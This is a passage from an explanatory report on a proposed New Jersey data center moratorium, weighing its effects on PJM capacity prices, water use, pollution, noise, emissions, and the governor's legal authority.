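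The two forecasts probably count different things. The 394 MW covers only centers already in service, while the 785 MW could be a forecast for a later year or include power that PSE&G has promised but customers aren't using yet. The end points may differ because PJM distinguishes between a zone's total data center demand and the part that its ordinary model misses, which it adds separately. Subtracting the existing 394 MW from 3,461 MW gives 3,067 MW, within 1% of 3,084 MW, so the 3,084 MW may be the additions alone, though this is a guess based on the arithmetic. Lahvis and colleagues also note that PSE&G's additions include the electrification of ports, so the figures may include more than data centers.

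Both forecasts could be too high. A developer planning one data center may ask several utilities for power while looking for a site. If each utility reports the request, PJM can count the same building two or three times, possibly in different states. Other developers ask for power before they have land, financing or a customer.

New Jersey has acted on a mistaken forecast before. In 2010 PJM warned that the state might face blackouts within two or three years, and the Legislature responded with a program to get 2,000 MW of new power plants built. The warning turned out to be a false alarm because PJM hadn't fully accounted for the recession.

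The forecasts' recent record is mixed. In summer 2025, large additions were 12% below forecast in PSE&G's zone and didn't appear at all in three other zones. But they were 14% above forecast in the zone around Chicago and 12% above it in Dominion's zone, which is mostly in Virginia. So at least some of the forecast demand is real.

PJM has since tightened its rules and now counts a large addition as firm only if it is at least 50 MW and the customer has made a financial commitment and also committed to take service, build or buy long-term supply. PJM may leave additions that don't qualify out of the forecast it uses for auctions. It has also hired a consulting firm, Charles River Associates, to prepare an independent forecast.

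Utilities have also started to lower their forecasts for large customers. PJM had planned a special purchase of 6,800 MW from new power plants to make up its shortfall. After the forecasts fell, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the purchase might be as small as 630 MW, according to Howland (2026) in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. A drop of more than 90% within a few months suggests that many of the projects were never very likely to be built.

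### Silverman's objection

Abe Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that a New Jersey moratorium would do much to lower electricity prices. He told Hayes that New York, which paused new hyperscale centers in July, differs because it has its own regional grid. In New Jersey, he said, "most of the pricing impacts are actually coming from out of state." He named Virginia, Ohio and Indiana as the region's leading data center states and said Pennsylvania also has far more data centers than New Jersey.

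A pause would have less effect on bills now than when New Jersey's zones paid more for capacity than the rest of the PJM grid. They paid more because there weren't enough lines to bring power in, so new demand in Newark could raise the price there without raising it in Ohio. Since the 2025/26 auction, the shortage has been region-wide and New Jersey has paid the common price, including in the July auction. A new data center in Virginia now raises a New Jersey household's capacity charge about as much as one in New Jersey does.

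Developers can also move their projects to another state. If New Jersey stops a 200 MW project and the developer builds it in Pennsylvania instead, the project is still on PJM's grid, and New Jersey households pay the same capacity price as if it had been built in New Jersey. They avoid the noise and the demand for water but lose the property taxes. New York has its own grid, so a project that moves from New York to Pennsylvania does leave that grid.

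At least 85% to 90% of the growth in data center demand that PJM forecasts is probably in other states. PJM has attributed about 30,000 MW of its forecast growth in peak demand between 2024 and 2030 to data centers. PSE&G's two forecasts imply growth equal to 8% or 10% of that, though the years don't quite match, and other New Jersey utilities would add something. But Lahvis and colleagues say that the state's share of new large demand is much smaller than its 10% to 12% share of total demand, so PJM may have discounted PSE&G's numbers. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM expects the growth to continue and that it could reach 70,000 MW by 2038.

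A three-year pause would also stop only part of New Jersey's growth in electricity demand. PSE&G's forecasts imply growth of roughly 500 MW a year, so the pause would delay about 1,500 MW. Duplicate requests and projects that go ahead despite the pause would reduce this figure.

### Would a pause cut the forecasts?

The coalition responds to the regional objection in its letter. One of the letter's seven conditions is that the state remove "duplicative or questionable projects" from forecasts to bring down capacity costs. The coalition also says a moratorium would be a model for other PJM states, and it tells Sherrill that her energy emergency orders can't succeed without fundamental changes at PJM as well.

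Forecasts do matter, but a state can challenge one without a moratorium. State ratepayer advocates and the market monitor have asked PJM to postpone December's planned auction until it removes data centers from the forecast, warning that customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026). Under PJM's new rules, utilities must give the regulators who oversee their retail sales a chance to review large additions, and PJM will consider the feedback. The BPU could therefore question PSE&G's 3,461 MW now. Utilities made this autumn's cuts without a moratorium in any PJM state.

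If New Jersey had taken 1,500 MW out of the demand forecast PJM used in July, households would have saved nothing on the capacity price. Under the rules that Lahvis and colleagues describe, PJM will pay its maximum price until it has bought 99% of the capacity it needs, and in July it got less than 96%. Demand would have had to be more than 5,000 MW lower before the price began to fall, and lower still before it dropped below the $325 cap. A 1,500 MW cut would have left PJM somewhat less short of power, but that benefit wouldn't show up on a bill.

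A pause could lower bills if the shortage shrinks. As supply rises from 99% to 101.5% of the target, the price PJM will pay falls by half. The July target was about 156,000 MW, so that range is 3,900 MW wide, and cutting demand by 1,500 MW could lower the price by almost a fifth of the maximum. On the $12 and $30 monthly charges in the earlier example, a fifth would be about $2 and $6. This is an upper estimate, because some plant owners would withdraw at a lower price. If utilities keep lowering their forecasts, an auction could end up in this range, and a pause in New Jersey would then lower bills for customers as far away as Illinois.

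A pause might reduce one cost for New Jersey, its share of the bill for PJM's special purchase. PJM proposed in July to divide that bill among zones according to how much their forecast demand grows between 2026 and 2028, so a zone with little growth would pay little. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* that federal regulators approved only part of the plan, because of concerns about who pays, and that PJM postponed the purchase. PJM would also have used a forecast it had already published, so a pause ordered now might come too late to lower New Jersey's share.

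### Would other states follow?

If every PJM state paused new data centers, the effect on prices could be very large, according to the market monitor's estimates. But the states whose participation matters most also have the most to lose. PJM expects the largest growth in its western zone, which covers utilities in Illinois, Ohio, Indiana and Kentucky, and very high growth in Dominion's zone, which is mostly in Virginia. A pause would stop an established industry from expanding in Virginia, while New Jersey would mostly give up planned projects.

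The region's governors have already cooperated on data centers. In January 2026, all 13 issued a joint statement of principles with the White House's National Energy Dominance Council. They supported long-term contracts for new power plants, paid for by data centers that hadn't arranged their own supply. Stopping data center construction would go well beyond those principles.

A single state can still change prices across PJM. In December 2024, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint with federal regulators that led to the current price cap. He did not pause any data centers to get it. Lahvis and colleagues, using Pennsylvania's estimates, put the savings at $45 billion over four auctions, including roughly $5 billion for New Jersey. Utility Dive reported that the market monitor put the savings across PJM at $3.2 billion for the 2026/27 auction alone. A governor who wants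 lower bills would probably do better to file another such complaint than to hope that Virginia follows New Jersey in pausing data centers.

### Why the savings would come late

PJM has already set the capacity price through May 2029. If the December auction goes ahead, it will set the price through May 2030. PJM holds smaller auctions afterwards to adjust for changes in the forecast, but the main auction determines most of the cost.

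The auction scheduled for May 2027 is the first main auction that a pause ordered this month could realistically influence. It covers the year starting in June 2030, six months after a three-year pause would have ended. The pause would therefore not give households relief on their 2027 bills.

PJM would also have to decide how a temporary pause changes its forecast. Data centers can take two to three years to build, so a project that had to wait until December 2029 might open in 2032. PJM could reasonably move that project to a later year in the forecast instead of removing it. The savings would then be temporary too, unless the state used the pause to write rules that made data centers pay their own costs. The delay could still be useful if enough new generation were built in the meantime, but new or expanded plants accounted for only 525 MW of the capacity in the July auction.

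The May 2027 auction could be important because the current price cap covers only the auctions through 2029/30. If regulators let the cap expire and the shortage continues, prices could go well above $325. Other factors would then affect bills much more than a pause would.

### Data centers that make their own power

A data center that generated all its own electricity and never drew on the grid would add nothing to PJM's forecast, so stopping it would not lower the capacity price. One that generated part of its electricity would add only the share it took from the grid. DataOne's original plan for Vineland was to take 15% of its power from utilities, which at 300 MW would be 45 MW. PJM would have to plan for more than that if the utilities also promised to cover the other 255 MW whenever the on-site equipment failed.

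PJM wants to make this distinction part of its rules. In July its board proposed that large new customers either bring new power supplies or let PJM cut their electricity first in a shortage. Starting with the 2029/30 auction, PJM would not buy capacity for new demand that was missing from the previous forecast until there was enough new supply to cover it. If regulators approve something like this, new data centers would have much less effect on the capacity price, so a pause would save less money.

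Some costs would remain. Lahvis and colleagues expect more data centers to mean more hours when power is scarce, and so higher prices for electricity itself, even if the centers agree to switch off in emergencies. Private power plants also compete with public ones for equipment. They cite an estimate that orders for gas turbines had reached 110,000 MW worldwide by the end of 2025, when manufacturers could build only 60,000 to 70,000 MW. A data center that buys its own turbine may therefore delay a plant that would have served everyone, though one that uses fuel cells would not add to the wait for turbines.

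The coalition seems to accept the case for self-supply, since its first condition includes requiring data centers to produce their own power. But neither its letter nor the petition exempts centers that already plan to do so. A pause with that exemption would still save most of whatever a full pause could save on capacity. The exemption would also encourage more sites to run their own generators, which people in Vineland might not want.

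## What do data centers do to water, air and noise levels?

A data center that generates its own power puts less strain on the grid but also exposes its neighbors to the exhaust and noise of a power plant. The Alliance and its allies worry most about water. Their estimates of water use are fairly accurate for some large data centers but not for Vineland's, whose developers expect it to use about a seventieth of the estimated amount. The coalition's greenhouse gas estimate also looks too high, although emissions would still increase a lot. The complaints about exhaust and noise are stronger, although few measurements from New Jersey have been published.

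### Cooling methods

Almost all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, compares the heat from one rack of AI servers to that of 30 natural gas boilers. Operators can remove this heat in several ways.

Evaporative cooling runs warm water from the building through a tower, where some of it evaporates and carries the heat away. The operator has to replace the water that evaporates and drain some of the rest because salts build up in it. This method saves electricity but uses a lot of water.

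A closed-loop system circulates the same liquid through sealed pipes, and fans or chillers release the heat outdoors. It needs little water after the first fill. However, some systems described as closed-loop pass their heat to an outdoor evaporative tower, which loses water through evaporation. Fernando Powers, a former power plant operator, told the Pinelands Commission in March that cooling towers are not fully closed systems.

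With misting, or adiabatic cooling, the operator relies on fans for most of the year and sprays water into the outdoor equipment only when the air is too hot. The engineering firm Arup notes that this makes the equipment more efficient in some weather.

In immersion cooling, the servers sit in a tank of fluid that doesn't conduct electricity. The fluid either stays liquid (single-phase) or boils off the hot chips and condenses on a coil above them (two-phase). The heat still has to leave the building, and an immersion-cooled center can use a lot of water or hardly any, depending on how it removes that heat.

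Saving water often takes more electricity, and cooling already accounts for 30% to 55% of a data center's energy use, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *AI set to drive doubling of electricity demand from data centres*. Many power plants also evaporate water. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) cites studies that put a data center's indirect water consumption, mostly at power plants, at 2.4 to 12 times its on-site consumption. A dry-cooled center may therefore move some of its water use to another county or state, though that would still help a town with a stressed aquifer.

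### How much water is typical?

Cooley and Shimabuku of the Pacific Institute, a water research group, collected figures for 65 facilities around the world from Google, Microsoft and a journal article. Average water withdrawals ranged from 270 gallons a day to 3.9 million. The median was 121,000 gallons, but a few sites with very high withdrawals raised the mean to 436,000.

Campaigners' figures come from the top of this range. ANJEC says that hyperscale centers typically use 3 to 7 million gallons a day, but the three facilities in the sample that used the most water averaged 3.1 million. Some industry representatives instead understate water use, saying that most data centers use no more than a large office building. In the sample, 91% used more than the average large office, which uses 18,000 gallons a day.

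Data centers also return a smaller share of their water than public water supplies typically do. The median facility consumed 74% of the water it withdrew, mostly through evaporation. The average for public water supplies across the contiguous United States is about 12%, since most water that goes down a drain returns to a river or the ground.

The coalition estimates that a 100 MW data center uses 528,000 gallons of water a day, as much as 6,500 homes use. Network World's *Why do data centers need so much water?* (2026) attributes nearly the same numbers to the IEA. The gallon figure is almost exactly 2 million liters, so it probably began as a round estimate.

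The comparison with homes is doubtful because it implies that a household uses 81 gallons a day, while the Indiana Geological and Water Survey uses a figure of about 300. At that rate, 528,000 gallons would supply about 1,750 homes. Perhaps the original comparison included only the water that households don't return.

### Why Vineland's estimate is 72 times lower

At the coalition's rate, a 300 MW center would use about 578 million gallons a year. DataOne's estimate for Vineland is about 8 million.

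Most of the gap comes from the cooling method. Evaporating a gallon of water removes roughly 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a 300 MW center at full power would evaporate about a billion gallons a year if it removed all its heat that way. The table compares this with other rates, including two that Cooley and Shimabuku cite from modeling studies. The table counts the full 300 MW as computing load, which overstates the totals a little.

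| Basis | Liters per kilowatt-hour | Gallons a year at 300 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Modeled rate for AI data centers | 1.8 | 1.25 billion |
| All heat removed by evaporation | about 1.5 | 1 billion |
| Coalition's estimate | 0.83 | 578 million |
| Modeled average, all U.S. data centers | 0.36 | 250 million |
| DataOne's estimate for Vineland | 0.01 | 8 million |

DataOne plans to cool the site with more than 400 fans and to use mist on particularly hot days, according to WHYY. The mist only has to supplement the fans. If it supplied a tenth of the cooling, 8 million gallons would last about four weeks, compared with less than three days if it supplied all of it. Four weeks seems reasonable for a New Jersey summer, so the estimate is plausible, although it comes from the developer and depends on the weather and on how warm DataOne lets its servers run.

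The two figures may also measure different things. The coalition doesn't say whether its rate includes water evaporated at power plants. If it does, some of the 578 million gallons would never have come from Vineland's pipes.

Vineland's water utility supplies more than 3 billion gallons a year. DataOne's estimate is about 0.3% of that, which few people would notice, at least on an average day. The coalition's rate would be 19%, and the city might well need new wells to supply it.

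Water use on hot days is more of a concern. Spread over four weeks, 8 million gallons is nearly 290,000 gallons a day, or about 3.5% of the city's average daily supply, and the demand would come when residents are watering their lawns. Centers that rely on evaporation use far more. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, write that a large one can often need more than a million gallons on a summer day, and that some planned facilities may need as much as 8 million. A utility has to size its pumps and treatment plant for such days, so a yearly total is not enough to judge a project.

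### Could the project generate water?

DataOne's earlier claim that the project would be a "net generator of water" had some basis in chemistry. Burning methane, the main ingredient of natural gas, produces carbon dioxide and water vapor:

CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O

A gas-fueled plant produces 36 tons of water for every 44 tons of carbon dioxide. One that emits a million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, about what DataOne's fuel cells would emit, therefore produces around 215 million gallons of water. Capturing 4% of that water would cover the 8 million gallons that DataOne now expects its center to need.

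DataOne would have had to cool the exhaust to condense the water in it. That is hardest in hot weather, when the center most needs water. The Pinelands Alliance reported after the January town hall that the system would need millions of gallons from the city to start, and would need stored water whenever the temperature passed 104°F. The Alliance expected a long heat wave to force the company to buy more from the city. It also noted that nobody had tested this combination of technologies.

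The fuel cells that replaced the engines also produce water vapor, but DataOne still plans to draw on the city's supply, so the center would be a net user of municipal water. It is also unclear what will happen to the water the center reuses. Casandia Bellevue, the Earthjustice attorney, has asked whether DataOne will eventually have to dispose of it and what chemicals it might then contain.

### Pumping from the Kirkwood-Cohansey aquifer

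Even 578 million gallons a year is only about one part in 30,000 of the aquifer's 17 trillion gallons, but pumping can do harm without removing much of the total. The aquifer is shallow and mostly has no clay above it, so the top of the groundwater is roughly level with the water in nearby streams and wetlands. A small drop in that level can dry out a pond while trillions of gallons remain underground.

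A pumping well lowers the water table around it and intercepts groundwater that would otherwise seep into a stream. Groundwater supplies most of the water in Pinelands streams, especially in dry months. In U.S. Geological Survey computer models of three Pinelands stream basins, heavier pumping reduced the streams' flow and lowered water levels in the wetlands. The size of the effect depended on the wells' location and depth. Some frogs breed in ponds that dry up every summer, and if a pond dries a few weeks early, its tadpoles may not have time to mature.

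The location and timing of pumping therefore matter at least as much as the annual amount. A center that uses most of its water in July and August pumps it when streams have the least spare water. The coalition points out that New Jersey has been under drought conditions since October 2024, except for three months in summer 2025.

At the coalition's rate, a 300 MW center would use about 32 times the 50,000 gallons a day that triggers the Pinelands Commission's aquifer rules. DataOne's average of 22,000 gallons a day is below that threshold. The Commission's staff warned that extra water may not be available for centers that would use a town's supply instead of their own wells, and that agreements already cap how much more water some towns can take. Fred Akers of the Great Egg Harbor Watershed Association told the Commission that Monroe's utility proposed to give a large part of its water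 allocation to a data center, which could leave too little for other development. He had also found nothing about data centers in the State Water Supply Plan.

These protections are weaker outside the Pinelands. The Pinelands Alliance (2025) asked whether the DEP would work with the Commission to enforce them if Vineland needed new wells. It cited Winslow Township, where a golf course nearly got permission to double its water allocation from an over-stressed watershed. Clayton Sand Company has also appealed the 2023 amendments to the rules, and the Pinelands Commission (2026) still listed the case in its July management report.

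### PFAS in cooling fluids

The Alliance's petition says that data centers use PFAS. The coalition says, more cautiously, that they "may" use two-phase immersion cooling and that some of the fluids for it contain fluorine and carbon. Many of these fluids are PFAS under broad definitions. They suit two-phase cooling because they boil at a fairly low temperature and don't conduct electricity or burn. Single-phase systems can use PFAS-free oils.

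There seems to be no public record of a New Jersey data center using two-phase immersion. DataOne's published plans for Vineland describe cooling with fans and mist. Immersion fluid is also expensive and stays in a tank, so it would probably escape through vapor leaks, spills or poor disposal rather than flow steadily into the aquifer. Some refrigerants in ordinary chillers also count as PFAS under the broadest definitions, but so do the refrigerants used in many supermarkets.

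The manufacturer 3M, which made some of the best-known immersion fluids, announced in 2022 that it would stop making PFAS by the end of 2025. Other companies have developed replacements, some of them also fluorinated. In September 2025 the federal Environmental Protection Agency said it would prioritize its review of new chemicals meant for data centers. That could bring new fluids to market sooner, though the Alliance wants a more cautious approach.

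A state could address this risk fairly easily by requiring developers to name their cooling fluids before a planning board votes. Without a pause, this rule would give the public the information about the fluids that the coalition argues a pause would provide.

### Generators and air pollution

Most data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts and test them regularly. ANJEC says these can emit 200 to 600 times as much nitrogen oxide per kilowatt-hour as a modern gas turbine. It gives no source, but the range is believable for an old diesel engine compared with a turbine that has good pollution controls. At the high end, a diesel generator running for 50 hours a year would emit as much nitrogen oxide in that year as a turbine of the same output running nonstop for more than three years. Testing alone can therefore add significant emissions, particularly at a site with dozens of generators.

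Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. Researchers have linked long-term exposure to fine particles with heart disease, lung disease and earlier death. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies diesel exhaust as a cause of cancer. This evidence comes mostly from studies of pollution from traffic, industry and power plants. Little research directly covers people who live beside data centers, but there is no obvious reason the same pollutants would be less harmful there.

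The risk depends on how long the engines run, how high the exhaust stacks are and which way the wind blows. A center that runs generators only for tests and power cuts poses much less risk than one that uses them as its main power supply, as DataOne did in Vineland without permits. The company's switch to fuel cells should be a real improvement for the neighbors.

About half of Vineland's residents live in census tracts that the DEP classifies as overburdened, meaning they have many low-income, minority or limited-English households. The Pinelands Alliance found that DataOne's lots fall just outside those tracts, but exhaust can easily drift into them.

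### Noise

Cooling with fans instead of evaporation saves water but can make a data center louder. ANJEC says that data centers generate continuous noise of up to 96 dBA (decibels weighted to match human hearing). That is about as loud as a lawn mower at close range. ANJEC doesn't say how far from the equipment the noise reaches this level, so the figure is hard to interpret.

Sound from a single source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A level of 96 dBA at 10 feet would be about 48 dBA at half a mile over open ground. New Jersey's noise rules limit industrial and commercial sites to 65 dBA at a home during the day and 50 dBA at night, so this example would only just meet the night limit. But 400 identical fans together are about 26 decibels louder than one. A planning board therefore needs a forecast of noise from the whole site at the nearest bedrooms, not just a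 manufacturer's figure for one fan.

A steady low hum can also be more annoying than other noise with the same dBA reading, because the scale gives low frequencies less weight and walls block them poorly. Published readings from New Jersey data centers are hard to find, even for Vineland, where neighbors have complained for about a year. The complaints are good evidence of a nuisance, but they can't establish whether the noise exceeds the limit or by how much.

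The World Health Organization's European office has advised keeping average night noise outside homes below 40 decibels, which is stricter than New Jersey's limit. Studies of road and aircraft noise link higher levels to poor sleep and, over many years, to heart disease. The comparison with data centers is imperfect because their hum never stops and lacks the sudden peaks of a passing plane.

Data centers may also harm wildlife. At the Commission's March meeting, Yeh raised concerns about the effect on nocturnal animals such as the Pine Barrens tree frog and the barred owl, which call at night to find mates. Commissioner Jessica Rittler Sanchez had a similar concern about threatened species.

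### The diesel spill in Secaucus

On the evening of September 11, 2026, about 5,000 gallons of diesel leaked from an outdoor tank at an Equinix data center in Secaucus, in the Meadowlands of northern New Jersey. The diesel ran into a small tributary of the Hackensack River. *Broken valves caused a data center to spill 5K gallons of diesel* (Warren, 2026) reported that Equinix blamed two failed valves in the system that filters the fuel.

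The DEP said crews contained the spill before it reached the river. They had recovered about 3,500 gallons by Monday, according to *Americans' data center fears are coming true* (Rogelberg, 2026). The DEP had not observed harm to wildlife, and there were no drinking water intakes nearby. Bill Sheehan, head of the conservation group Hackensack Riverkeeper, doubted that the creek was unharmed. He and the mayor, Michael Gonnelli, wanted the state to claim damages from Equinix.

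Campaigners used the spill to call for a statewide halt. Their press release, *Advocates Call for Statewide Data Center Ban* (Insider NJ, 2026), places the fuel in the Hackensack River in its headline but correctly refers to a tributary in its text. Sherrill also alluded to the spill, telling Kahn that "government comes in" where companies left to themselves would find it cheaper to dump pollution in the local river.

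This was the state's largest data center spill, nearly three times the 1,800 gallons that another Equinix center spilled in North Bergen in 2022. Rogelberg counts at least 10 diesel spills at data centers nationwide in the last couple of decades, the largest of 15,000 gallons. Other industries spill far more oil, but every new center with diesel backup adds tanks and valves that could leak.

A moratorium on new centers would not have prevented this spill, because Equinix has run the Secaucus center since 2001. Tank inspections and better containment would have had a more direct effect. A pause could affect the center Equinix plans to build next door. *Data center company that spilled fuel into the Meadowlands plans another center* (Warren, 2026) reports that it should open by 2030. The DEP gave that project a flood hazard permit in December 2025, but a week after the spill Equinix had not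 applied to the agency for any other permits.

### Checking the 13 million tons

The coalition estimates that data center growth in PSE&G's territory would add 13 million metric tons of greenhouse gases a year, equal to 19% of the state's 2030 target. It uses the forecast in which demand grows by 2,299 MW. Data centers drawing that much extra power all year would use about 20.1 million megawatt-hours, so the estimate implies 0.65 metric tons per megawatt-hour.

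An emission rate of 0.65 tons per megawatt-hour is high. An efficient new gas plant emits about 0.4, and PJM's average has been roughly 0.35 in recent years because nuclear plants supply about a third of its power. A gas plant would have to waste more than 70% of its fuel's energy to emit 0.65. Bloom's figure for Vineland works out at 0.38 if the fuel cells supply all 300 MW, or 0.44 if they supply 85%. United Nations researchers, in a forecast reported by Zawya, expect data centers worldwide to use 945 million megawatt-hours in 2030 and emit 399 million tons, or 0.42 tons per megawatt-hour.

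| Emissions rate | Tons per megawatt-hour | Tons a year from 2,299 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by the coalition | 0.65 | 13 million |
| UN forecast, worldwide | 0.42 | 8.5 million |
| Efficient new gas plant | 0.40 | 8.1 million |
| Vineland fuel cells at 300 MW | 0.38 | 7.6 million |
| PJM average | 0.35 | 7 million |

The coalition could reasonably object to using PJM's average, because nuclear plants already run as much as they can and new demand is mostly met by gas and coal plants. A mix of about 60% efficient gas and 40% coal would reach 0.65, but coal supplies much less than 40% of PJM's power, and most of the plants that can raise their output burn gas. A rate of 0.5 for new demand seems more likely, which would give about 10 million tons. Including methane leaks from wells and pipelines would raise that total, and accounting for hours when centers run below full power would lower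 it.

A fair range is probably 7 to 10 million tons a year if all the forecast centers open. That would be 10% to 15% of the state's 2030 target, which is about 68 million tons by the coalition's figures, and would still make the target considerably harder to meet.

A pause until late 2029 would push many of these emissions past the 2030 deadline. But if developers built the same centers in Pennsylvania or Ohio instead, New Jersey could get closer to its target with little or no benefit to the climate.

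## Does the governor have the power to order a moratorium?

Sherrill could probably stop state agencies from issuing some of the permits that new data centers need, at least for a year or so. She probably could not stop towns from approving data centers, and a three-year halt on all construction would almost certainly need a law. These are predictions, because the courts never decided whether the best-known precedent, Governor Brendan Byrne's 1979 pause on building in the Pinelands, was legal.

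### Where the power comes from

New Jersey's constitution gives the governor executive power and supervision of every principal state department. The governor therefore needs no special authority to issue an executive order to a department, as long as the order is consistent with the laws the department administers. Builders and towns aren't part of those departments, so an order that binds them must have authority from a statute.

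Courts enforce this limit. In 2010 Governor Chris Christie issued an executive order to make labor unions subject to the state's restrictions on contractors' campaign contributions. An appeals court struck the order down in *Communications Workers of America v. Christie* because Christie had used power that belonged to the Legislature.

The governor has less control over the BPU than over the DEP. In *Executive Order No. 1*, Sherrill describes the board as "in but not of" the Treasury, meaning it is attached to the department but doesn't answer to its head. Governors appoint the commissioners, who then serve fixed terms and have to decide cases on the evidence. In the order, Sherrill tells the board only to "consider" pausing utilities' requests for higher rates, as far as the law permits.

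A governor has much more power in an emergency. The main statute is the 1942 Disaster Control Act. It covers natural and other disasters that endanger people's health, safety or resources and are too large for towns to handle. During such a disaster, the governor can issue orders that bind private citizens. The coalition asks Sherrill to use her emergency powers, but the petition doesn't say which power she should use.

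Governor Phil Murphy used the Disaster Control Act in April 2020 to stop nonessential construction across the state for about five weeks. The coalition doesn't mention this order, although it is closer to a halt on private construction than some of the precedents its letter cites. But a contagious disease that could spread on building sites is a much easier emergency to prove than a shortage of power plants.

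### Sherrill's electricity emergency

Sherrill signed two electricity orders on January 20, 2026, her first day in office. In Order 1 she declared an affordability emergency, noting that the average residential electricity price had risen by well over 33% between June 2023 and June 2025. She told the Board of Public Utilities to give households bill credits, review the charges on their bills and study how utilities make money. She also wrote that nothing in the order supersedes any federal, state or local law, so the order would be a poor basis for overriding a town's zoning.

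Order 2 is more useful to the petitioners because it gives a reason to slow growth in electricity demand, which a moratorium could do. In the State of New Jersey's *Executive Order No. 2* (2026), Sherrill declared a state of emergency under the Disaster Control Act and a separate energy law, and she named data center demand as a major cause. She put PJM's capacity shortage at 4.5 gigawatts, about as much as nearly all of New Jersey's households use, and warned of blackouts that could interrupt medical care and water supplies. She wrote that the region needs new power plants or "a slowdown in demand growth" to avoid that risk.

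However, almost everything she ordered was about power supply. She told agencies to speed up solar projects, battery storage and upgrades to gas plants, and she set up a task force on nuclear power. The one instruction aimed at large customers gave the BPU 45 days to start work on duplicate requests for power, and nothing she ordered restricted construction.

The electricity emergency still seems to be in force. The State of New Jersey (2026) lists 28 orders by Sherrill up to October 10, none of which ends the January declarations or is about data centers. By contrast, she formally ended three other emergencies this year within about four days.

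An emergency under the Disaster Control Act can last for years. Murphy declared one over COVID-19 in March 2020, and the Legislature said in 2021 that it would continue until the governor ended it, according to a later order from the State of New Jersey. In February 2026, Sherrill extended the emergency to April 2 to give nurses and physician assistants time to adjust to new rules (New Jersey Governor's Office, 2026).

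The separate energy law is stricter. Byrne used it to declare a motor fuel emergency in June 1979. According to his order, printed in the State of New Jersey's *Acts of the Second Annual Session* (1979), an energy emergency can last up to six months and requires the energy commissioner to find that a supply shortage endangers the public. Sherrill cites no such finding in Order 2, and a six-month emergency starting on January 20 would have ended in July. If the 1979 terms still apply, the law probably can't support a moratorium without a new declaration.

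Courts have also set limits on the Disaster Control Act. In 1981 Byrne declared prison overcrowding an emergency and moved state prisoners into county jails. The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld this in *Worthington v. Fauver* (1982), even though the overcrowding had built up slowly, but said that emergency orders must be rationally related to protecting the public and go no further than the emergency requires. Governor Thomas Kean continued the arrangement in his first order, according to Rutgers University's *Governor Thomas H. Kean Executive Orders*, and later governors kept renewing it. In *County of Gloucester v. State* (1993), the court decided that the arrangement had gone on too long.

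The 1982 ruling helps Sherrill because it suggests that a problem doesn't have to be sudden to count as an emergency. But a court would also ask how a moratorium would help. A pause in New Jersey alone would do little for electricity bills before 2030, so high bills are a weak justification. The risk of blackouts is a better one, because every large data center that doesn't open slightly reduces PJM's power shortage. Even then, a governor would find it hard to explain in advance why the emergency will last exactly three years.

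### The petition's model, Executive Order 7

On January 23, *Executive Order No. 7* (Sherrill, 2026) barred state agencies from proposing or adopting rules for 90 days. Agencies had to withdraw proposals that were not yet public. They could ask the governor for an exception if, for example, the delay would endanger public health or safety, cause a missed court deadline or cost the state federal money.

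New governors often want time to review rules that their predecessors left unfinished. Sherrill also wanted to avoid rules that would impede "the creation, growth, or expansion of business enterprises", which is nearly the opposite of what the petition asks for. Agencies kept issuing permits, and nobody had to stop building.

The Alliance's comparison works only at a general level. Order 7 was a temporary pause, with exceptions, to allow time for a review. It told state agencies to stop writing optional rules for three months. A governor clearly has the power to do that, but it doesn't follow that she can tell a company to stop building on its own land for three years.

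Order 7 is also a slightly awkward model for the petition because the Alliance wants the state to develop standards for data centers. If the DEP had been ready to propose such standards in February, the order would have delayed them until late April unless Sherrill made an exception.

### Byrne's Pinelands order

The coalition cites four older precedents in its letter, and the strongest is Governor Byrne's Executive Order 71 of February 8, 1979. Congress had created the Pinelands National Reserve the previous autumn, and the federal Secretary of the Interior had asked Byrne to set up a planning body for it. Byrne created a planning commission and barred state agencies from giving final approval to development in the reserve while the commission worked.

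Developers could apply for an exemption. In the protected core, they had to show a compelling public need or extraordinary hardship. Elsewhere in the reserve, they could instead show that the project fit the order's aims. Two-thirds of the commission had to agree, and the commission could not approve anything that might substantially damage the area's natural resources. The halt would end after 18 months, or sooner if the Legislature passed a consistent law or the Secretary approved a plan.

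Byrne did not declare an emergency. He cited the constitution and state statutes in general terms as his authority. He gave orders only to state agencies, but he "requested and encouraged" towns and counties to act consistently with his aims.

Rutgers University's *Governor Brendan T. Byrne and the New Jersey Pinelands* describes the order as one of the farthest reaches of executive power by any American governor. It overstates what Byrne ordered when it says that all development stopped, because a builder who already had every state permit, or didn't need one, could carry on with local approval.

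The general halt seems to have begun with Order 71, although Yeh dates the pause to the summer of 1978 and credits it to the Pinelands Review Committee. The committee existed by then, but a table of old orders from the legal research company Fastcase describes it as a committee "to approve only State projects". Byrne also recorded in his order that about 2,100 homes, on almost 3,900 acres, had won approval in the Pinelands in 1978.

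Byrne's order was in force for less than five months before the Pinelands Protection Act replaced it on June 28, 1979, and extended the halt to county and municipal permits. The new Pinelands Commission's plan took effect on January 14, 1981. The halt depended on the governor alone for only about a fifth of the 23 months between the order and the plan.

### What the courts said about it

The New Jersey Builders Association sued eight days after Byrne signed the order, arguing that he had no power, "constitutional or otherwise", to limit construction in the region. The Supreme Court of New Jersey took the case early on its own initiative, because builders could suffer for up to 18 months if the order turned out to be unconstitutional. But the Pinelands Protection Act took effect before the justices ruled, so in *New Jersey Builders Association v. Byrne* (1979) they dismissed the case as moot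 and expressed "no view as to the validity of the Order".

The order came up again in a case about a housing project in Evesham Township. Orleans Builders and Developers had received the town's approval in 1971 for 1,523 homes and had built 568 by February 1979. It still needed sewer permits from the DEP, which refused to consider them without approval from the Pinelands planners. Orleans argued that the order was unconstitutional and that the state owed it compensation for the delay.

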